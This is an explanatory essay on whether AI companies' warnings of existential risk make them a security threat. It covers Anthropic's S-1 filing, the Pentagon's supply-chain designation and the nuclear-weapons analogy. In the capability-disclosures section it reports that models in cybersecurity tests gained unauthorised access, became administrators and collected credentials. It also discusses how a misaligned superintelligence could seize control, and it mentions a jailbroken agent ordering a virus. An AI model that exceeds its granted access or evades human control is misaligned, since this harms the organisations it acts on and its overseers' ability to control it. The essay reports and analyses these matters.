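# Are AI companies' warnings of existential risk evidence that their products are a security threat?

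## What have AI companies warned of?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, and some of their leaders say it could cause human extinction. In 2026 some commentators, and by some accounts US officials, concluded from these statements, as the companies had not, that the state should treat a firm as a danger if the firm believes its technology might kill everyone. The company most affected by this argument was Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco and makes the Claude models. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, judged that no AI company had done more to warn the public about its own technology, and that none had seen its warnings turned against it "quite so brutally". Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the companies said, and their warnings differ considerably.

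Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models. Much of what their leaders warn about is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures where people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered from it.

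People who worry about AI catastrophe mostly have two routes in mind. The first is misuse, in which a person, group or government gets a capable model to help with something terrible, such as making a new pathogen or attacking a power grid, and the model does what its user wants.

The other route is loss of control, where the harm comes from the AI system's own behaviour. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, so they are far from neutral, but people who take the risk seriously generally accept this reasoning. Developers train a model with an automated process that sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, sometimes trillions, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody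 can reliably tell from the weights how the model will act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. So a model can end up pursuing something its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, might be able to take power away from people for good. It might do so deliberately, to stop them from building a rival system, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with human survival.

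Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe from misuse, and they use the word "irreversible" only for loss of control. In its filing to investors, by contrast, Anthropic lists both misuse and autonomy as things that could make an advanced system an existential risk.

### General warnings

Most of the well-known statements are general warnings that future or more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, not claims about any particular model. They come from groups, executives, employees and company lawyers.

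The most famous warning is a one-sentence declaration that a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published on 30 May 2023. It said, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a sitting US congressman. Signing committed them to very little, because the statement gives no probability or date. Someone could have signed in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. The statement also names no system, but the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*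 of the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". The number tends to be repeated without that wording. Nolan (2026), for example, in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. On a natural reading, Amodei's phrase also covers a war or an engineered plague from which civilisation eventually recovers, so his figure for extinction alone could be much lower. The quoted estimate also has no end date, and it does not make clear whether he assumed that governments and companies would try to prevent the outcome.

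Other executives have given equally stark warnings without a number. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also quote Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation.

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to wield it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and sensibly. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amodei had already been warning for years about bioweapons, AI escaping human control and lost jobs.

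Amodei's warning in September was different because it had a short deadline. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he thought AI could, within six to twelve months, be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that took over the entire internet. He was forecasting what AI might soon be able to do, not announcing that Anthropic had such a system.

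### The September 2026 statements

Employees can speak more bluntly than chief executives, and three at Anthropic did so in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He expected that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that gather power and resources of their own.

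*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes more of Coxon's words and includes replies from two colleagues who had stayed. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His reason was that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

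Only Coxon warned of destruction "this decade", although VandeHei and Allen opened their report by attributing that warning to Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, and Marks named no year. Coxon and Marks were mainly reporting what others in the industry believe, while Hubinger gave his own probability, which he qualified with the word "personally", so it is not the company's estimate.

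Hubinger's estimate was also not about the products Anthropic was selling at the time. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that he judged current models to be low-risk. He could consistently believe that and still expect later models to be dangerous. Anthropic's official position also put the current risk low. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was therefore getting more worried about models that already existed, but its rating was still far below the level of risk Coxon described.

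VandeHei and Allen complained that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. They also wrote that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat. That is a fair reading of the three posts, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's timeframe of six to twelve months.

### What Anthropic told investors

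A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first tell buyers what could go wrong. The September posts made this routine duty difficult, and Semafor (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, asked how the lawyers would handle it. A writer at the website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, a serving head of alignment science would be on record contradicting the prospectus.

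Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which ran to more than 250 pages. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the warning that made the headlines, that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning applied to systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security measures, and Anthropic thought the danger greatest if someone misused, copied or weaponised them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic did not quite assert this in its own voice, but wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised such concerns.

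Later accounts left out much of that. Below its headline, ABC News reported that Anthropic had said "its products" could pose an existential risk, and Nolan wrote of the technology the company sells. The sentence in the filing is about advanced AI in general, whoever builds it, and gives no date. The argument that the warnings are an admission about Claude depends mostly on reading them as being about Anthropic's own products.

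Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who thinks the danger is grave, made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both complaints can be right. Risk factors exist to warn people that they might lose money, so lawyers have reason to list every risk while asserting as little as possible about each. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considered existential risk too serious to leave out, but it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks that outcome is.

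### Capability disclosures

A capability disclosure is a statement that a particular existing model can do a particular dangerous thing, usually with test results. The main example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but withheld from general release, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This warning doesn't depend on any prediction about superintelligence. The harm still depends on somebody with bad intentions getting access, which is why Anthropic restricted who could use the model.

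Anthropic followed the disclosure with a warning about competitors' future products. It issued the warning when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said that many other companies might have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and might release them with weaker safeguards.

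The October filing mixes the two kinds of statement, which are easiest to tell apart by their verbs. Anthropic was warning in general terms when it wrote that advanced systems "could" pose existential risks. It also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights another disclosure, that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the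 models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

These admissions are more modest than the warnings of human extinction, but more useful to a security official because they are verifiable. Nearly all the extinction warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet.

| Kind of statement | Who speaks | Which systems | Over what period | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
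| Joint declaration, May 2023 | Lab heads, academics, public figures | Future AI | None given | None given |
| Amodei's 10–25% | One chief executive | AI in general | None given | None given |
| Employees' posts, September 2026 | Researchers in their own names | Coming superhuman systems | From "the next few years" to a decade | For Hubinger, that alignment remains unsolved |
| Existential-risk passage in the S-1, October 2026 | The company, under securities law | "Sufficiently advanced" AI from any developer | None given | Inadequate safeguards, oversight or security |
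| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The company | One existing model | The present | That a malicious user gets access |

### Hazards and security threats

Everything in the table describes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. A security threat, in the strict sense, is an actor that is both able and disposed to harm a state's security. An ageing dam above a town is a hazard, and an owner who has written to the council about its cracks is responsible for that hazard and may well be negligent. But the letter does not make the owner a threat in the way that a saboteur with explosives and a plan to breach the dam would be.

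Officials often use "threat" to mean either a hostile actor or a dangerous thing. The distinction matters in this dispute because some legal powers apply to hostile actors and others to dangerous things. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic, for instance, is a finding that a supplier could expose federal systems to sabotage or subversion.

Under these definitions, the terrorist or hostile government that misuses AI is a threat in the strict sense, and the lab is the unwilling source of the tool. If humans lost control of AI, the dangerous actor would be a future AI system, and the lab would be among its victims. No one in the warnings quoted here says that a lab wishes the United States harm. Coxon criticizes the companies most directly, and he accuses them of recklessness.

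The companies' products could still be a security threat, because a supplier that cannot fully control its product can endanger a customer without any ill will. A government may close an unsafe dam whatever its owner's intentions. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Nolan quotes, that misaligned behaviour inside the company could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". A defence official could reasonably ask about that risk before putting Claude on a military network.

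Nolan and Stan between them supply most of the dates for 2026:

- **January–February:** Amodei publishes his essay. President Trump says he has ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over military uses that also leads to the Pentagon's designation.
- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- **June:** The US government issues an export-control directive, an order restricting foreign access, which Stan describes as a White House shutdown of Anthropic's flagship models.
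- **August–October:** A district court largely sides with Anthropic over the designation, a divided appeals panel then upholds it, three researchers go public with their fears, and the company files its S-1.

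## Does comparing AI to nuclear weapons invite state control?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei attacked the Trump administration's plan to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." He wanted the US government to keep a powerful technology away from a rival state. Six weeks later, technology analyst Ben Thompson used the same remark in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* to explain why the US government might want to break Amodei's company.

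Thompson was writing just after a contract dispute came to a head. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing the supply-chain-risk designation. Even people who sided with the Pentagon on the contract wondered why it would cripple one of America's best AI companies. Thompson thought Amodei had already given the answer. His argument has four premises:

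1. Some capabilities are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons.
2. AI is on its way to being a capability of that kind, and nobody has argued this more loudly than Amodei.
3. A company that holds such a capability and also dictates terms to the armed forces is building a power base that could rival the state's.
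4. No state will tolerate a rival of that sort. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".

Thompson concluded that the United States had two options. Either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He granted that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military", so his case depends on AI continuing to improve. Someone who expects progress to level off soon can accept the other three premises and still reject the conclusion.

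Thompson's argument does not depend on the risk of human extinction, and it would be just as strong if Amodei believed that AI was perfectly safe, so long as AI was also very powerful. It applies only to a company that is both powerful and unwilling to comply. A weak company that refused the Pentagon would only lose a contract, and a powerful one that complied would fall under the first option and be left alone. Under the strict definition of a security threat, the company's power gives it the ability to do harm, and its refusal is supposed to count as the disposition to do so.

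Anthropic's refusal to sell its service for two particular purposes is poor evidence that it wants to harm the Pentagon. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration in 2025, describes a more concrete worry at the Pentagon. Officials feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of a military operation, or that its restrictions might reach them indirectly, through another contractor whose product ran on Claude. Both are sensible fears for a defence ministry. But Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the existing contract did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly, however strongly it objected to what the military was doing.

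### Prediction and justification

Thompson begins his essay with international law, which he calls fake because no body can enforce it against a strong state. He then applies the same reasoning to domestic politics and writes that "might still makes right". Many readers thought he was defending Hegseth's actions, and some accused him of endorsing fascism.

He denied it in an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show. He said the essay "was not a normative article" and that he wished he had included that caveat. He had used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to the people who hold power, not to himself. He also thought the designation was probably too broad, and he regretted having put the whole burden on Anthropic when the White House could have offered to work on surveillance law.

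The four premises do read as a description of how states behave, but the essay around them is more partisan than Thompson remembered. In it he says he doesn't trust Amodei's judgement on national security, would rather the US government held this power than Amodei did, and would prefer not to entrust humanity's future to such a company. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, an index of his articles on the subject, still describes Anthropic's concerns as legitimate but its position as "intolerable and misaligned with reality".

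Wiblin objects that Thompson goes from describing what powerful actors tend to do to saying what everyone else should accept. The objection is right, as one of Thompson's own examples illustrates. Thompson told TBPN that he ultimately pays his taxes because otherwise someone with guns will come to his house. That is true of every tax, fair or unfair, so it is no help in judging which taxes are fair. Similarly, a government's readiness to crush a company is no evidence that the company deserved it, so Thompson's argument fails to justify the designation.

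Thompson's argument still holds as a forecast, and he mostly wanted Anthropic to hear it as one. He told TBPN he had made the piece free so that people connected with the company would see it, because he thought they had spent years on theoretical arguments about AI without asking how "the people with guns" would react. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, with addressing that question in an article about bombing data centres.

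The forecast has a mixed record so far. Eight months later, neither of the two options had come about. Anthropic had fought the designation in court instead of submitting, and in October it filed to go public with Amodei still in charge. Thompson could answer that AI had not yet reached the level that would make the choice unavoidable. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to test until AI reaches that level.

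### Whether the state can share its force

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, thought Thompson's argument "has to carry the day". In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion, he argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. He says this is why American law lets a citizen own a gun but not a tank with a working cannon, let alone a nuclear bomb. One nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy any city he chose. People in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so Smith thinks a company that demands full control over it is in effect asking to own one.

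Smith's version applies to every frontier lab and doesn't depend on anyone's refusal. He says that if Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each had one, Amodei, Altman and Musk would rule as warlords, and governments would survive only as relics. He expects any state, democratic or not, to try to take control of frontier AI as soon as it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

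He adds the condition that the superintelligence stays under its owner's control. If humans lose control of AI altogether, the outcome that most worries many people at Anthropic, the company has no empire. The fear that a company will become too powerful is therefore different from the fear of runaway AI, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Smith also tells Anthropic that it can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and that there is "simply no third option". This overlooks regulation. The sociologist Max Weber's classic definition of the state refers to a monopoly on *legitimate* force, which a state can keep while it licenses other people to hold weapons and inspects what they do with them. Smith moves toward this view in the second half of his essay, where he complains that AI coding agents are available to everyone with no licensing or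 monitoring. He imagines a heartbroken teenager who jailbreaks one (gets it past its safeguards) and has it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. The danger in that story comes from a customer, who would have had the same tool even if Anthropic had agreed to everything the Pentagon asked.

The venture capitalist Erik Torenberg put the case as a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026). In mid-1945, President Truman faces an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. McBombalds, a private company that sells fast food and weapons, calls to say it has two working atomic bombs. Truman offers to buy them. The company's head, J. Robert Oppenheimer, replies that the board isn't comfortable with dropping them on cities. He offers to stage a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or to supply a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. McBombalds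 will keep its own arsenal, which won't have the switch, and assures Truman that its executives can be trusted.

Torenberg, of Andreessen Horowitz, admits that the right answer is "not obvious". He asks Anthropic's defenders why anyone other than the elected government deserves the power. That is a fair question, but his story is slanted against Anthropic. In it, McBombalds refuses the only use Truman has for the bomb, and Truman has no other supplier. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work and withheld two uses, and it said these limits had not so far held back the military's adoption of its models. Torenberg also writes that if Amodei is right, Amodei already has such a weapon, while Thompson granted that nobody does yet.

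### What Amodei's comparison commits him to

A defender of Amodei might answer that he was only using a figure of speech. "A bit like" is a weak phrase, and he was making the narrow point that it is foolish to sell an adversary the means to overpower you. In his comparison, Nvidia is the reckless seller and the buyer is the danger. Nobody took him to mean that the government should destroy Nvidia.

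This reply works against people who quote the Davos remark on its own, but not against Thompson, because Amodei has made the substantive claim at length without the metaphor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one country's military alone controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", other countries could no more defend themselves than mice could against humans. He thought that AI-controlled drone swarms might beat any army, and he was not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI. In holding these views, Amodei has accepted Thompson's second premise, whatever he said at Davos.

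Amodei even partly agreed with the third. He ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, and he put AI companies fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He called this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He wrote that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could still use their products to manipulate huge numbers of people, and that ordinary corporate governance would probably not be enough to restrain them. He disagrees with Thompson about the remedy. He fears a world where too few people have their "fingers on the button", and he wants limits on both companies and governments.

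The comparison also predates the quarrel with the Pentagon, and people worried about safety have drawn Thompson's conclusion from it too. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it insane that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote in a memo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*.

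*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, argues that the labs themselves invited state control. It argues that they spent years calling for controls on the spread of AI, as if it were a nuclear weapon, and that this was partly an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The controls would have kept out competitors and left a few labs as the trusted guardians. The labs did not foresee that a government might agree about the danger but reject them as guardians. Takshashila offers no evidence about the labs' motives, but its point about consistency holds without it, because a company that asks the state to treat AI as a matter of national security should expect the state to take an interest in the company.

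In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why the nuclear analogy applies almost everywhere except to private control, given that American law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said that society has to decide which of these products people may have, and that the company's job is to work with the government to remove the rest. As an example, he cited Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, to test its models on nuclear technology.

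Clark's answer explains why a government would not want to shut the factory. It is a weaker argument for leaving the factory in private hands, since most governments would want to control a plant that made nuclear weapons, even if it also made other things. It also assumes that Anthropic can reliably remove the dangerous products, but the company has told investors that people have already got around its safeguards.

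Dwarkesh Patel makes a better version of this argument by comparing AI to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy, whereas a nuclear bomb does one thing. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including the nuclear bomb. Free societies banned or regulated those weapons without claiming a right to requisition any factory and destroy any manufacturer that objected. This narrows Thompson's argument a good deal, because it separates control over particular uses from control over the companies. It doesn't defeat Thompson's argument, because a lab that could build superhuman hackers and robot armies to order would be a different kind of manufacturer from a textile mill.

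### Why Anthropic and not its rivals?

If AI companies are building something like private nuclear weapons, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are building it too. Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, when the designation was still only a threat. He allowed that AI's strategic importance might turn a contract dispute into a national security issue "if there weren't other AI companies, but there are". The Pentagon could buy from one of them instead. He had heard that it was reluctant to do so because Claude was the only leading model then connected to its classified systems, and connecting another would be a nuisance. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement for classified use.

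Wiblin tested the objection by asking what a government would do if it really believed that companies were building something as dangerous as private nuclear weapons. He would expect it to deal with the whole industry, worry about designs leaking to China, propose legislation and keep AI researchers on its side. In March 2026 he saw none of this. Instead, he saw the government punishing one company over contract terms, even though that company had done the most to alert it to the danger.

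Thompson can partly answer this, because refusal matters in his argument as well as power. OpenAI reached a deal with the government and Anthropic didn't, so a state that cared about obedience would treat them differently. But a company that agrees this year can refuse next year, when its models are much stronger, so a government afraid of rival power bases would want some lasting control over all AI companies. OpenAI's terms also may not have been so different from Anthropic's. Wiblin says the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending the contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. Thompson found the deal hard to parse, but as he understood it, the Pentagon would be bound only by the law, while OpenAI could stop its models from carrying out domestic surveillance.

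Hyperdimensional adds two facts that count against the view that fear of AI's power lay behind the designation. The government had not applied the label to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that Ball describes as linked to the Chinese military. Ball also says the administration did not believe in rapid progress and thought AI capabilities had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. Officials who believed that had rejected Thompson's second premise, so they can hardly have been acting on it.

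Other explanations better account for the choice of Anthropic as the target. Ball says the administration saw Anthropic as a political enemy, and was probably right to. Smith thinks it regarded the company as "woke". The newsletter Programmable Mutter suggests that an administration fond of top-down authority had come to depend on AI companies to carry out its plans, and wanted to discipline them. None of these writers had inside evidence of what Hegseth was thinking, but their explanations, unlike the nuclear analogy, predict that one company would suffer.

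The objection that rival labs are equally capable therefore defeats the argument as a reason to single out Anthropic. How far it weakens the broader case for state control depends on how close the race remains. Dwarkesh Patel says that if only one company could build the robot armies, and its lead looked insurmountable, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private, but he expects many competitors. A few weeks after he wrote, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it thought rivals might match within a year. Such a lead isn't insurmountable, but it shows that one lab can pull ahead. Smith's warlords raise another difficulty, because competition between several overly powerful companies protects customers more than it protects the state. Patel replies that the Pentagon and the White House would be no better as stewards, and that "nobody is qualified" to manage the development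 of superintelligence.

### Who decides for the military?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a case for state control that does not depend on the nuclear analogy. In a post on X quoted by Stratechery, he asked, "Do you believe in democracy? Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders ..." He thought that even modest-sounding conditions on military use let the supplier set policy, because somebody must decide what counts as an autonomous weapon or a defensive use. It may be unclear, for example, whether a carrier group parked off a hostile coast is defending anything. Thompson called this a good argument but described his own as "much more basic and brutal".

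Luckey's argument would apply to any military supplier, however weak its product, so Amodei's warnings about AI add nothing to it. Anthropic's defenders also accept this argument more readily than any other part of the case against the company. Ball thinks it doesn't sound right for a private company to limit how the military uses technology. He admits that such limits are common. For example, a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and Starlink's terms can rule out particular countries. But he distinguishes a technical limit, such as a warranty that lapses above a certain altitude, from an instruction not to fly that high. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like the instruction, and he thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms.

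However, the government had already agreed to the two restrictions. The Biden administration negotiated them, and the Trump administration reviewed and accepted them when it expanded the deal in July 2025. Elected leaders had exercised their authority by signing. They were entitled to change their minds, and nearly everyone on Anthropic's side says the Pentagon could have walked away. Dwarkesh Patel says that as defence secretary he would have turned down the deal, for the same reason he wouldn't let Musk keep a right to switch off Starlink in a war Musk thought unauthorised. Ball suggests that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, advised its contractors not to accept policy limits from their own suppliers, and written a new procurement rule against such limits for AI in classified settings. That would have addressed both of the Pentagon's stated worries without affecting the rest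 of Anthropic's business.

So the democratic argument supports the government's right to choose its suppliers and end the contract, but it doesn't justify punishing a company that would rather not be a supplier. Wiblin goes further and argues that the freedom to turn down the state's offers is part of what separates a democracy from China or North Korea. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is awkward for Luckey but doesn't settle much, since an elected government isn't obliged to follow a poll.

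Thompson's rejoinder is harder to dismiss. People repeatedly told him that Congress would never pass a law on AI surveillance, so Amodei had to stand firm. He shared their alarm, but he told TBPN that this reasoning amounts to "giving up on the democratic process" and leaving important decisions to unelected people. Ball, who is more pessimistic about American institutions, warns against assuming that government control is the same as control by the people. John Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, noted that Congress was missing from the whole affair, "right down to the name" of the department, which the administration calls the Department of War although only Congress can change its legal name. Luckey was appealing to elected authority in general, but here the executive was exercising its own authority without any new law.

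### How the United States took control of the atom

The real history of nuclear weapons is a poor precedent for what happened to Anthropic. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and operated plants for it under contract. In June 1945, a group of the project's scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged a demonstration similar to the one in Torenberg's story. But the government had owned the bombs from the beginning, so it could overrule the scientists without coercing anyone.

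Torenberg calls the government's ownership of the project "circumstantial", but on TBPN Thompson treated it as one of the main differences between the two technologies. He said government contracts for AI run to single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending was approaching a trillion dollars a year, which companies can recover only by selling to everyone. He compared this with the early days of Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce would sell chips to the government but refused to design them for it, because the market was too small. The government is therefore one of many customers for AI. Controlling AI is also harder in practice, because inspectors can track and intercept fissile material much more easily than software.

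After the Second World War, Congress decided by statute who would control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and gave the government ownership of fissile material and, with small exceptions, of the plants that produced it. The rules applied to everyone, regardless of a company's relations with the army. In 1954 Congress loosened them so that private companies could build and run reactors under licence. Anthropic has this licensing model in mind when it writes, in a safety document that Dwarkesh Patel quotes, that the most advanced AI may need governance closer to that of "nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to that of software.

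The courts have also ruled against a president who took over companies he thought essential to a war. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his government to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without authority from Congress. Truman gave the mills back, even though the state had all the guns, as Thompson rightly says.

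Legislation is thus a third option, so Thompson is wrong to claim that the choice is binary. But the 1946 act took an entire field out of private hands. Under a similar law for AI, Anthropic would lose far more than two clauses in a defence contract, and its competitors would all be affected too. The nuclear precedent is a reason not to punish one company for its defiance, but it does support state control of a dangerous technology, whoever makes it.

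Some of the people who object most strongly to the designation are wary of that too. Dwarkesh Patel thinks Anthropic was naive to ask for regulation, because a government could make terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" mean whatever it wanted. It might count a model that refused to help with mass surveillance as an autonomy risk. He would instead ban particular destructive uses and pass laws to restrain the government's own use of AI. Amodei said he too would support new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, against AI-powered abuses by the state. In another essay, he announced that Anthropic was publishing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and would put substantial money behind it.

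## What can a warning prove?

A simpler argument than Ben Thompson's relies on the warning alone. It holds that the state should treat a company as a danger because the company has said its technology might kill everyone. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* extends this to arrest, on the grounds that you would expect anyone who testified to making a world-ending tool to be "immediately marched out in handcuffs".

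A warning might support any of four conclusions:

- Advanced AI is dangerous.
- This company's present product is dangerous.
- The company is hostile or unreliable.
- The state is justified in acting against the company.

Each of them needs at least one premise that the warning doesn't supply.

### The missing premises

A warning is good evidence that advanced AI is dangerous only if the speaker is sincere and in a position to know. Philosophers disagree about how much to trust a bare assertion. Tyler Burge thinks people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), points out that a fact about the speaker can cancel that entitlement. He imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You believe him at first, but when you open your eyes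 and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you stop.

Burge's principle also doesn't help when experts contradict each other. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). A listener can't believe both, and so has to ask what each of them could have observed and stands to gain.

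To apply the warning to the company's present product, someone must show that the product already has the properties the warning describes. Hubinger thinks it doesn't, since he rates current models as low-risk. The computer scientist Cal Newport tries to show that some existing systems do in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, arguing that Hubinger must really mean a narrow class of current AI agents. In these agents, a simple program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, sometimes for days without supervision. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few checks on what they may do. This usefully separates a risky kind of system from the coding assistants that millions of people use every day. But Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, which Newport doubts such agents can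 become on their own. Newport is therefore giving a different warning, and he needs his own evidence for it.

Newport also reads the posts as a threat, as his title shows. People who make a threat are normally prepared to inflict the harm they describe, whereas people who give a warning hope to avoid it. Newport says the employees described a weapon of mass destruction and said they had no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes contain neither statement, and in one of them Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best".

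A warning can still count against the company that gives it. The law in many countries is harder on people who knowingly take an unreasonable risk with others' lives than on people who fail to notice the risk. A company that has published a warning can't say it failed to notice. Someone accusing the company would still have to show that carrying on was unreasonable, which depends on the precautions the company takes and on what would happen if it stopped.

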